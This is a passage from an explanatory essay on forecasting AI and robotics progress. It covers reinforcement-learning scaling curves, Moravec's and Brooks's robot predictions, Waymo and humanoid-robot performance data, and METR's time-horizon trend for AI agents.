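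The largest published experiment of this kind concerns language models. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on it, a GPU-hour being one graphics chip running for an hour. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They set aside 1,000 problems and, after every 100 training steps, measured the share of correct answers over 16 attempts at each one. This pass rate can't exceed 1, so they fitted an S-curve:

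R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B).

Here R is the pass rate after C hours of training, R₀ is the starting rate and A is the ceiling. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at a pass rate of 0.25 and has a ceiling of 0.61, with Cmid at 4,000 hours and B equal to 1. After 4,000 hours it has made half the possible gain of 0.36 and reaches 0.43. After 16,000 hours it has made 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, of the gain and reaches 0.54. After 100,000 hours it reaches 0.60. The fourfold increase in compute added 11 percentage points, and the next sixfold increase added about 6. Most of the real curves had a B between 1.6 and 2.4, so they rose more steeply and flattened sooner.

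Khatri and colleagues combined the best settings they found into a recipe called ScaleRL and ran it for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted a curve to the first 50,000 hours, excluding the unsteady first 1,500, and got a ceiling of 0.645. The rest of the run followed the curve closely, and a new fit to the whole run gave a ceiling of 0.655. In a second test, with a much larger model, they fitted a curve to the first 16,000 hours and correctly predicted the run up to 45,000 hours.

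The main test was easier than a doubling of compute suggests, because little improvement remained. By the fitted curve, the model had made 93% of its eventual gain at 50,000 hours and would have made 98% by 100,000. If its score started at 0.25, that is a rise of about two percentage points. A forecast of no further change would have been nearly as accurate. Khatri and colleagues allow an error of 0.02 in the ceiling, because three identical runs gave slightly different values.

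The ceiling was still worth knowing, and it depended heavily on the choice of curve. A power law, which is normally used for the earlier stage of training on text, gave a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted to the same data. Leaving out the first 5,000 hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 0.74, while the S-curve's stayed at 0.645.

Different recipes had different ceilings. More precise arithmetic in the last layer of the network raised the ceiling of an early recipe from 0.52 to 0.61, although it made little difference to the finished recipe on the same model. Three other changes to ScaleRL also raised it:

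| Change | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
|---|---|---|
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens (pieces of text), not 14,000 | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| A larger batch of answers for each update | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| A larger model | 0.610 | 0.710 |

A recipe with a higher ceiling can look worse for a long time. If both batch sizes start at 0.25, the fitted curves put the small batch at 0.50 after 4,000 hours and the large batch at 0.31. The large batch doesn't catch up until about 42,000 hours. Anyone who compared the two after a short run, without fitting curves, would choose the small batch, even though its ceiling is lower.

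The extrapolations also worked only for recipes that remained stable. The starting recipe broke down after about 3,500 hours, when the model's answers had become so long that the software cut off more than 10% of them. A version of the recipe published by the Chinese company DeepSeek lasted about 6,000 hours before breaking down. A smooth curve fitted to the early part of either run would not have predicted the breakdown. Judging the method only by its stable runs is a bit like testing cost forecasts only on technologies whose costs fell, as Farmer and Lafond did.

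### Two curves through the same points

In the 100,000-hour run, the first half of the data already included most of the bend. Forecasting is harder when the curve has barely begun to flatten. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-curve with a log-linear law, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points:

R = R₀ + k log(C/C₀).

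Cheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics problems, and a second copy on the same problems plus some programming. They fitted a curve to the first 200 training steps of each run, then continued training to step 350, by which point each run had used nearly twice as much compute as at step 200. They evaluated the models on separate tests of mathematics, programming and planning, whereas Khatri and colleagues had mainly tested on problems of the kind used in training.

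They plot the later scores but don't list the errors. Their fitted constants still show how far apart the forecasts were. These are the values for AIME 2024, a mathematics competition on which the untrained model scored 14.3%.

| Training problems | Curve | Fit to the data (R²) | Value at step 200 | Forecast for step 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | S-curve | 0.979 | 33.7% | 36.0% |
| Mathematics | Log-linear | 0.976 | 33.8% | 38.2% |
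| Mathematics and programming | S-curve | 0.992 | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Mathematics and programming | Log-linear | 0.977 | 47.3% | 54.9% |

All four curves fit the first 200 steps very well (an R² of 1 would be a perfect fit). In the mathematics run, later scores followed the log-linear forecasts more closely. In the mixed run, later scores levelled off, and the S-curve forecast them better on AIME and most of the other tests. A forecaster who chose the log-linear law for the mixed run at step 200 would have predicted an AIME score about nine points higher than the S-curve forecast, and would have been much too optimistic.

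The S-curve fits slightly better in the mixed run, but it also fits better in the mathematics run, where it forecast less well. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that both formulas approximate the same learning process over a limited range, so a close fit within that range is weak evidence about what happens later.

Even the ceiling can depend on how one measures compute. For the mixed run on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the S-curve has a ceiling of 48.5% when fitted to GPU-hours and 38.0% when fitted to training steps. The model scored 36.7% at step 200, so the first fit leaves room for about 12 more points and the second for about 1.

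Forecasts were more reliable for mathematics than for programming and planning. The average score over five tests was smoother than some of the individual scores, because their ups and downs partly cancelled out. Someone could therefore forecast the average well and still be wrong about the one test that matters for a particular use.

A law fitted to mathematics also doesn't show how training affects other abilities. After 200 steps of mathematics training, Qwen's score on MATH500, another mathematics test, had risen from 75.5% to 87.4%, while its score on a test of software tool use had fallen from 30.9% to 22.7%. The measured gain also depends on how many attempts the model gets at each problem. On AIME 2024, training raised the share of single attempts that were correct from 16% to 33%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved 27 of the 30 problems and the trained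 model solved 25. That difference could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that the trained model could solve a wider range of problems.

### From compute to a date

To turn a scaling law into a date, a forecaster has to know how fast compute will grow. In the earlier example, a model reached 0.54 after 16,000 GPU-hours. The same curve reaches 0.58 at 44,000 GPU-hours, 2.75 times as much. A company that doubles its training compute every six months will get there in about nine months. If it doubles compute every year, it will take about a year and a half, and if it keeps its compute fixed, it will never get there.

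Compute growth depends on chip prices and on how much a company is willing to spend. Kurzweil's curves for the price of computing cover only chip prices. For robots, the scarce input may be recorded experience, in which case the forecaster also needs to know how fast it grows.

New methods are even harder to allow for. The curve in the example has a ceiling of 0.61, so a forecast based on it would rule out a score of 0.62 with any amount of compute. If the company switched to a larger model that raised the ceiling to 0.71, as in the ScaleRL experiments, and the other constants stayed the same, it would reach 0.62 at about 16,400 hours, close to what it had already used on the old model.

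Trends over time have the advantage of including the effects of new methods invented along the way. A scaling law for one fixed Atari program, for example, would not have accounted for the better algorithms that came after it. But a forecaster who uses a scaling law has to state any assumptions about inventions and budgets separately, while a trend over time leaves them hidden.

### The cost of further gains

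In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much compute further gains from RL would require. He used two graphs OpenAI had published of o1's scores on AIME. Using 100 times as much compute to answer each question raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for RL training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concluded that RL training would need 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from 20% to 80%. A later graph for OpenAI's o3 model supports this, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% as RL training compute increased 10,000-fold.

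One likely reason is that RL provides very little information for the compute it uses. A model learning to predict text gets feedback on every word, but in RL it may write thousands of words before receiving a single reward. Ord estimates the difference at more than ten-thousandfold.

Ord also estimated that an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much RL compute. Each such improvement had required about 100 times as much pretraining compute, which Ord treated as equivalent to 1,000 times as much inference compute. He then squared the 1,000 to convert it to RL compute. He cites Jones for the 1,000, but in Jones's Hex experiments a tenfold increase in training compute was equivalent to about a 15-fold increase in search compute during play. A hundredfold increase would then be equivalent to a 225-fold increase, and squaring that would lower the final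 estimate from a million to about 50,000. Neither estimate is reliable, since small Hex networks may be a poor guide to language models.

Ord's argument about budgets is simpler and stronger. RL was cheap to expand while it was a tiny part of training costs.

| RL compute, as a share of first-stage compute | Increase in total training compute if RL grows tenfold |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
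| 100% | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times |

In July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that its Grok 4 model had already reached the third row. Ord thought the other leading companies were not far behind. He expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase after GPT-5, and called that "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, he also wrote that slower progress from compute "lengthens timelines".

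Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions both the data and the conclusion. The o1 graphs had few data points, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from their compute axes. The slope also depends on the training method. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, the method DeepSeek had used, although these experiments used much less compute than OpenAI's. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was such a small part of the total.

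Ord had argued that much of the gain from RL comes from letting models think for longer, which makes every answer more expensive. Epoch AI accepts this but adds that the cost of reaching a given level of performance then falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score. Each token cost more, so the total price fell by less than the token count, about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that the cost of a given level of AI performance generally falls five to ten times a year.

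Results from 2026 fit Ord's account of costs better than his expectation of slower progress. Cheng and colleagues cite Meta's April report that its model's training scores rose log-linearly with RL steps. The scores were still rising, but in the pattern Ord described, where each equal gain requires multiplying the number of steps. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also rose steeply during 2026.

The leading companies haven't published enough to show how much of that rise came from RL or what it cost. They may have paid for far more RL, found cheaper ways to do it, or started from better base models. A forecaster who extrapolated only from the cost of RL with 2025 methods would have missed any gains from cheaper methods or better base models.

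## Robotics forecasts and measured robot performance

Forecasters have used the price of computing to predict the arrival of robots as well as thinking machines. Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University, who spent decades building mobile robots, estimated how much calculation a human brain does and worked out when a cheap computer would match it. He also predicted which household chores robots would do and by when, so people can check his forecast. Cheap computers seem to have reached his estimate earlier than he predicted, but robots still can't do some of the chores he expected by 2010.

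### From the retina to the brain

Moravec started with the retina because engineers had already programmed computers to do similar work. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) describes it as checking a million small patches of an image for edges or movement about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per check, so matching the retina takes

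10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 for the whole brain. This scaling assumes that tissue for steadying a hand does as much calculation, for its size, as tissue for detecting edges.

His earlier estimates were lower. Moravec (2004) gives their history in *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

| When he made the estimate | Basis | Operations per second | Machine | Expected date |
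|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching operations in the brain | 10^12 | A million linked chips, costing billions of dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | The same | 10^12 | A supercomputer | Late 1990s |
| Mid-1980s | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

The second forecast was right about the hardware. By 1998 the best supercomputers did a trillion calculations a second, but Moravec had raised his requirement a hundredfold. Nobody was using such machines to run robots, and Moravec pointed out that it made little sense to use a $20 million computer to imitate one person.

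His predicted date stayed near 2030 between the third and fourth estimates, even though the computing power he required per dollar rose a hundredfold. Computing prices had fallen faster than he expected, which roughly offset the increase.

Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, disagreed with the whole approach. He thought the computers of the 1970s were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. The later success of neural networks, which needed enormous computing power, supports Moravec's view that those computers were too slow, but it doesn't show that computing power was all that robots lacked.

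### Faster computers, slower robots

In *Rise of the Robots*, written around 1999, Moravec compared future robots with a series of animals. He dated only the first and last stages. The two middle dates below are interpolated, assuming steady exponential growth.

| Stage | Instructions per second | Date | What the robot should be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 5 × 10^9 | 2010 | Simple chores, under fixed programs |
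| Mouse | 10^11 | About 2019 | Improve with practice, guided by built-in rewards and penalties |
| Monkey | 5 × 10^12 | About 2031 | Rehearse in a simulation and learn by imitation |
| Human | 10^14 | 2040 | Reason and generalise |

By about 2009, $1,000 bought roughly 10^12 calculations per second, based on the peak speed of a graphics card. That was 200 times the computing power Moravec thought a lizard-level robot would need. If computing power per dollar doubled every sixteen months, as Kurzweil reports, $1,000 would have bought Moravec's estimate for a human-level robot by about 2018, or by about 2022 if only a tenth of the peak speed is usable.

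Moravec expected the lizard-like robots of 2010 to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. He described robot vacuum cleaners quite accurately, down to the docking station where they recharge. Taking out the garbage has proved much harder. Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed 14 robot tasks for Epoch AI in *Where Autonomy Works* and included two robots that could do parts of this one. Neither had removed a bag from an indoor bin or closed it. This part of the 2010 forecast is therefore at least 16 years late, despite far more computing power than Moravec thought necessary.

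Moravec's mouse stage is also behind schedule. He expected a robot to try different ways of doing its job and gradually favour those that earned rewards, which is essentially RL in the customer's home. In early 2026, however, developers were still tuning most robots for particular tasks before demonstrating them. But he correctly foresaw that large computers at the factory would do much of the training and that manufacturers would copy the results into many robots with modest processors.

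Moravec also explained what would prove him wrong. If computing power wasn't enough, he wrote, people would eventually find skills that robots couldn't manage even with as much of it as the whole brain has. It is too soon to say whether taking out the garbage is one, because his timetable gives programmers until 2040 and his estimate of the brain's computing power may be too low. Kurzweil's is 200 times higher. Moravec's claim is hard to disprove if defenders can keep raising the estimate.

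The best-known explanation for the lag is *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that computers easily beat people at arithmetic but struggle with things a small child finds easy, such as recognising objects and moving around a room. Moravec attributes this to evolution. Our ancestors' survival depended on sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so the brain became extremely good at them. Arithmetic never mattered for survival, and we do it so inefficiently that a machine can beat us with very little computation. People therefore misjudge how hard a task is for a machine if they go by how hard it feels to them.

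This explains why experts in the 1950s, after seeing computers calculate, concluded that robot cleaners were a decade or two away. It explains the failure of Moravec's own dates less well, because he had tried to allow for it by using a visual task to estimate the brain's computing power. His calculation left out the long process of trial and error that gave animals their skills, and a faster processor doesn't replace that process. The retina also has nothing to do with touch, so it was a poor guide to the computing power needed to control hands.

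### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, published a long list of dated predictions and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) says he used his 42 years in the field to judge how fast research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change each move. He did not extrapolate from a trend. Most of his predictions are that something will not happen before a given year.

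The outcomes below come mainly from that scorecard and from a later review, Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

| Prediction | Date | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in a major US city | Not before 2032 | Waymo offered something very similar in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo was in ten markets by March |
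| Lab robot that can carry a parcel from a vehicle to inside the front door | Not before 2025 | No plausible demonstration |
| Lab robot that can get around almost any US home, including steps | Not before 2026 | No demonstration |
| Robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one kind |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Still open |
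| AI system with a continuing existence, at the level of a mouse | Not before 2030 | Still open |

Brooks's record looks good, but a prediction that something won't happen before 2028 comes true even if it never happens. Someone who predicted that every invention on this list would come after 2100 would have been wrong only about the ones that have already arrived. Brooks's dates are more useful because he set them close to when he thought progress was possible. He says he was a little too optimistic overall, and he had hoped to see a parcel-carrying robot in a laboratory by now.

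Brooks's clearest miss was the San Francisco taxi service, which came about eight years before his earliest date. He replies that Waymo's cars rely on remote staff, so they aren't driverless in the sense companies were promising in 2018. He wrote in January that the cars were believed to need help every few miles. But Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports figures from California's regulator of 4.9 stops for remote help per 1,000 miles, or about one every 200 miles. The count may omit quick confirmations that don't stop the car. Even so, the cars seem to depend on people much less than Brooks thought, which weakens his defence.

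Company executives made larger errors than Brooks in the opposite direction, predicting progress too early. Brooks collected 20 of their forecasts for self-driving cars, most of them from around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he judges that none of those came true. A forecaster who made all the executives' dates several years later would have been more accurate than both the executives and Brooks about the San Francisco service.

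In 2025 Brooks added a prediction that usable robot dexterity "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". The prediction will be hard to score because he also accepts that dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic. Scoring would be much easier if he had specified a speed and success rate for a task such as buttoning a shirt.

### Driving

Experimental cars could stay on a road long before they could carry passengers without a driver. In October 1995, Carnegie Mellon's Navlab V drove itself more than 95% of the time on a trip from Washington, D.C., to San Diego, using a laptop that ran 25 million instructions per second. In 2004, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a desert race for vehicles with nobody on board, and the best one covered about seven miles. In the next year's race, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. These results don't form a trend,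 because Navlab had people ready to take over and the two races used different routes with no ordinary traffic.

Waymo's weekly ride counts are a better series. The company's announcements appear in Oh's *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*, Mathews's *Alphabet's robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone after doubling ridership* (2024) and InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*.

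| Date | Paid rides per week | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | 3 months |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 6 months |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 11 months |

Waymo's weekly rides have grown quickly, but the doubling time has lengthened at every step. A forecast for March 2026 made in April 2025 from the previous two points would have been about 880,000 rides a week using an exponential and about 460,000 using a straight line. The straight line was much closer to the actual figure. However, four rounded figures, which Waymo announced when it reached convenient milestones, are too few to establish that growth is linear.

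California's monthly figures use the same definition throughout and show more of the fluctuations. Hubbard puts Waymo's weekly rides in the state at 330,400 in April 2026, an average of about 288,000 in July and August, and 357,000 in September. The summer dip roughly coincided with a pause in freeway service that began in May. A forecaster who extrapolated from these figures in August would have predicted a further decline, but September was a record month.

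Ride counts also reflect demand, permits and the number of cars, not just driving ability. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles in California than in the second, but rides fell by 3%. The cars carried no passenger for nearly half of those miles. Between the two quarters, collisions per million miles, counting even minor contact, fell by about 40%, from about 10 to 6. The rate of remote help per mile didn't change, so whether Waymo's driving improved depends on the measure. The regulator has published seven quarters of collision data in its present format, which is enough to start looking for a trend but not to forecast five years ahead.

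In November regulators interrupted the service again. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November, and that the next day another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market the same day but continued rides on city streets. No one could have predicted the date of the ban from the ride counts, but similar incidents in May gave anyone forecasting freeway rides reason to allow for another pause.

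### Running

Humanoid robots have improved much faster at running. In April 2025, 21 of them entered a half-marathon in Beijing and only six finished (Mukherjee, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*, 2026). China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) adds that all six took more than two and a half hours and that operators guided the robots throughout. A year later, a robot from the Chinese company Honor navigated by itself and finished in 50 minutes 26 seconds, faster than the human record of 57 minutes 20 seconds.

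Honor's robot averaged just under 12 minutes per five kilometres, faster than any person has run that distance. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected a two-legged robot to reach this standard in 2028, so this seems to have happened about two years earlier than they forecast.

Times over shorter distances also dropped steeply. The 400-metre record for large humanoids fell from 1:28.03 at the 2025 World Humanoid Robot Games to 38.15 seconds in August 2026, according to Zhang, Tao and Sun (2026) in *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on*. At the opening ceremony, a robot ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026). Four days later, Tiangong Ultra ran 8.64 seconds in the final, as Global Times reports in *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot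 games close* (2026).

These results are too few to fit a trend, since even the 400 metres has only two annual results. If the 400-metre time fell by the same factor each year, a robot would run it in 16.5 seconds in 2027, at 87 km/h, and in about 7 seconds in 2028, at 200 km/h. Grip, motor heat and air resistance will presumably slow the gains before then, but we can't predict when from the race times.

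The conditions also changed. The winner of the 2026 half-marathon had no operator to guide it, so comparing times alone understates its achievement. The number of teams at the Games rose from 280 to 666, which would tend to improve the records by itself. A robot can also get faster through stronger motors or longer legs, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to better training.

Brooks calls most humanoid displays theatre. He says developers use RL to perfect dances and somersaults for the exact floor and walls where the robot will perform, and that the robot does no real-time sensing. This criticism applies less to a robot that navigated a 21-kilometre course on its own. But a half-marathon follows a hard road chosen by the organisers, so it doesn't test whether a robot can walk through an unfamiliar house and step over a towel, as a child can.

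### Handling objects

For robot hands, the best recent evidence is a snapshot. These are some of the results that Rivière and Denain collected in February 2026.

| Task | Success rate | Speed compared with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Over 99% | Similar |
| Folding napkins for 24 hours (DYNA Robotics) | 99.4% | About 60% |
| Sorting packages for an hour (Figure) | About 95% | About a quarter |
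| Folding T-shirts and shorts (Physical Intelligence) | 95% | About a fifth for simple items |
| Threading shoelaces (ByteDance) | 83% | About a fifth |
| Folding harder items, such as jeans (Physical Intelligence) | 75% | A tenth or less for jeans |
| A set of difficult tasks, including turning a key (Physical Intelligence) | 52% on average | About a fifth for the key |

Raising a robot's success rate from 95% to 99.9% greatly increases the number of items it can handle in a row without a failure. By the same arithmetic as in Fogelson and colleagues' model, a robot has about an even chance of handling 13 items in a row at the lower rate and 693 at the higher rate.

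Some failures also disrupt work more than others. DYNA's robot folded more than 850 napkins in its 24-hour run with no human intervention, so it kept working after the few it got wrong. Amazon's warehouse robot needs human help in the rare cases it can't handle. For a customer, the time between interventions may be a better measure than the success rate, but companies seldom publish it.

Most of these results involve repeating a short action. Robots do much worse at long tasks with many different steps. In the closest attempt at assembling IKEA furniture, a robot positioned the planks while a person drove the screws. No general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad, and none had tried to connect all the cables inside a PC. These tasks therefore have no trend to extrapolate, as was the case when DQN scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge.

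We can't fit a trend to the shorter tasks either, because the results come from different robots, objects and companies. Sorting the success rates by date would mainly show which task each company had chosen to demonstrate. Rivière and Denain's task definitions could provide a series suitable for fitting a trend if somebody tested robots on them every year with new objects. The 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games expanded their contests in logistics, hospitality and household work, and the results could also become useful for this purpose if the rules stay the same.

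### Data, contact and reliability

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* treats self-driving cars as a notable exception to the difficulty robots generally have in unstructured places. The reason is partly physical. Rivière and Denain explain that a robot can be ten centimetres off course when crossing a room, but not when picking up a glass. Hands must also control the force of contact. Simulations of moving through a space carry over to the real world more reliably than simulations of handling objects, where small errors in friction or stiffness can ruin a grasp.

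Reinforcement learning (RL) needs a great many trials, which are practical to run when a simulator is accurate, so it suits running and acrobatics. Developers of robot hands rely more on imitation, in which the robot learns to copy a person's demonstrations. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot an easy version of tying shoelaces, and the robot succeeded 70% of the time. For a messier version, it used 3,000 demonstrations and the robot succeeded 40% of the time. ByteDance's shoelace system combined demonstrations with RL and reached 83%, but the setups differed too much to attribute the gain to RL. The race results are therefore better evidence about RL than the laundry results. The doubling times that Dorner found for simulated robots are a poor guide to either, since they measure learning speed in simulation.

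Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) says that future progress will depend on high-quality training data and better use of general models and simulation. Language models could start with text that people had already written, but nobody had a comparable store of recordings showing what a hand did and felt. Variety probably matters as much as quantity. Physical Intelligence trained a tidying robot on data from about 104 homes, and in unfamiliar homes it performed nearly as well as a version trained in those homes.

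A scaling law for robot data would help forecasters, and there are early signs of one. The venture-capital firm Bessemer Venture Partners, which as an investor has reasons to welcome such a result, describes EgoScale, a paper from February 2026, as the first strong evidence that a robot's performance rises predictably with the amount of data in its initial training. Even a predictable rise could be slow. Suppose every tenfold increase in data halved a robot's failure rate. Going from 95% to 99.9% success would then take about 440,000 times as much data. If each tenfold increase instead cut failures by a factor of ten, it would take only 50 times as much. To predict when robots will reach a given success rate, a forecaster would need to know how much each tenfold increase reduces failures and how quickly companies can collect recordings.

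Collecting data is easier once a robot is good enough to sell. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in one quarter, and every mile could provide data. DYNA's robot folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months, but that work provided no data on folding jeans. Moravec expected sales, investment and ability to reinforce one another, starting with simple cleaning robots. iRobot has sold tens of millions of those, but they did not lead to robots with useful arms anywhere near as soon as he predicted.

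Making a robot reliable takes time even when its average performance is good. Moravec found that factories rejected mobile robots that got stuck or fell down stairs after a month of flawless work, and he put the acceptable minimum at six months. A robot that acts every ten seconds for 20 hours a day performs about 1.3 million actions in six months. To have an even chance of completing them without a serious failure, it could fail only about once in 1.9 million actions. A laboratory demonstration of a few hundred attempts can't establish a failure rate that low.

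Averages can also hide failures that happen together. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. Some sent requests for remote staff to confirm what to do, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Brooks describes intersections blocked by waiting cars. Waymo's usual rate of remote help would have been of little use in predicting this, because the cars don't normally all need help at once.

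### Whether general models could speed things up

The main reason to expect faster progress in robotics comes from language processing. Researchers once trained a separate model for each language task, until adapting one broadly trained model began to work better. Rivière and Denain see early evidence of the same change in robotics. Toyota Research Institute compared the two approaches in 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, and the broadly trained model matched or beat the single-task models on nearly all tasks. A model from Physical Intelligence could fold 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, which a robot trained on one kind of shirt would probably not manage.

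Leading language and vision models can also help robots decide what to do. Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models for this purpose. Such models went from almost no success on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games to mastering most of them within months. If planning is what holds robots back, household robots could improve just as abruptly.

Brooks thinks the main obstacle is dexterity. By his account, widely used robot hands had hardly improved in the 40 years before he made his predictions, and learning methods haven't sped up their improvement since. Most of the recent progress came from suction grippers, which are now good at picking objects from a jumbled pile. He argues that companies are collecting the wrong data and teaching the wrong thing, because their training largely ignores forces and inertia. A robot trained this way may make the right motions to fold a shirt but fail to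 detect that the cloth is slipping. Physical Intelligence's robot is a partial counterexample, since it opened a lockbox and a door with a key, apparently without force sensors. But it was slow, and it had probably trained on those locks.

Brooks is also sceptical about how quickly people will buy robots. He cites a chief executive's forecast that 10% of US households will have humanoid robots by 2030, and says no technology has ever spread that fast. Even if robots suddenly became more capable, companies would still have the slower work of building factories, meeting safety rules and repairing machines in people's homes.

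Both sides could be right about different jobs. Tidying a bedroom depends heavily on knowing where things belong, and a robot that drops a sock can pick it up and try again. Better general models should help with that fairly soon. Threading a flexible cable through a cramped PC case depends more on touch and fine control, and the advantage of general models there is much less clear. In early 2026, robots in regular commercial use still mostly did simpler work that purpose-built systems could already handle.

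Robot hands have improved slowly, but that is weak evidence against a sudden improvement. The 2025 half-marathon also gave little sign that a robot would beat the human record a year later. Housework, however, requires many more skills than running fast on a road. Brooks says an expensive robot that can get around almost any US home won't be on sale before 2030, and he now doubts that 2030 is late enough. His doubts will look misplaced if, before the end of 2027, a company demonstrates such a robot working without a remote operator in an ordinary cluttered house with stairs.

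## Measured trends in AI agents

AI agents that work on a computer have a long series of comparable test results, which no household robot has. METR has measured the time horizon of leading models released since 2019. The time horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to roughly a human working week in autumn 2026. Forecasters publicly extended this trend in January 2026, so their predictions can now be checked.

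### Timing people, then models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the method. The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out one kind of file from a list of four, took seconds. One of the longer tasks, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took a person eight hours. METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, who made over 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean time of the successful attempts. Researchers estimated the length of the 21 tasks for which nobody had been timed.

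Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(h/t))).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length for a person, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is 50%. The constant β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and averages about 0.6. With β at 0.6, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour ones. Its success rate would be 80% on tasks of about 24 minutes.

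A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long a model works unattended. Agents usually finish much faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The people METR timed were new to each project. When Kwa and colleagues tried tasks from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times. If that ratio held for longer tasks, work that takes a newcomer 40 hours would take a regular maintainer between two and eight.

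### A trend with several slopes

The first published trend was exponential, with a doubling time of about seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240). The horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate. OpenAI's o3 was already well above the long-run line, so METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) warned that recent models might predict future progress better than those from before 2024.

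In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and removed some faulty ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the doubling times on both versions of the suite.

| Models in the fit | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The revised figure for 2019 onwards still uses the old estimates for the earliest models. A doubling time of 196 days means 3.6-fold growth per year, and one of 89 days means 17-fold growth. Part of the difference between the suites comes from the choice of tasks. On the revised suite, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, which makes the trend line steeper.

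The slope is still more reliable than any single horizon, because many errors affect every model alike. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's stronger professionals may have taken the harder tasks, which could distort the trend, but this has not been tested.

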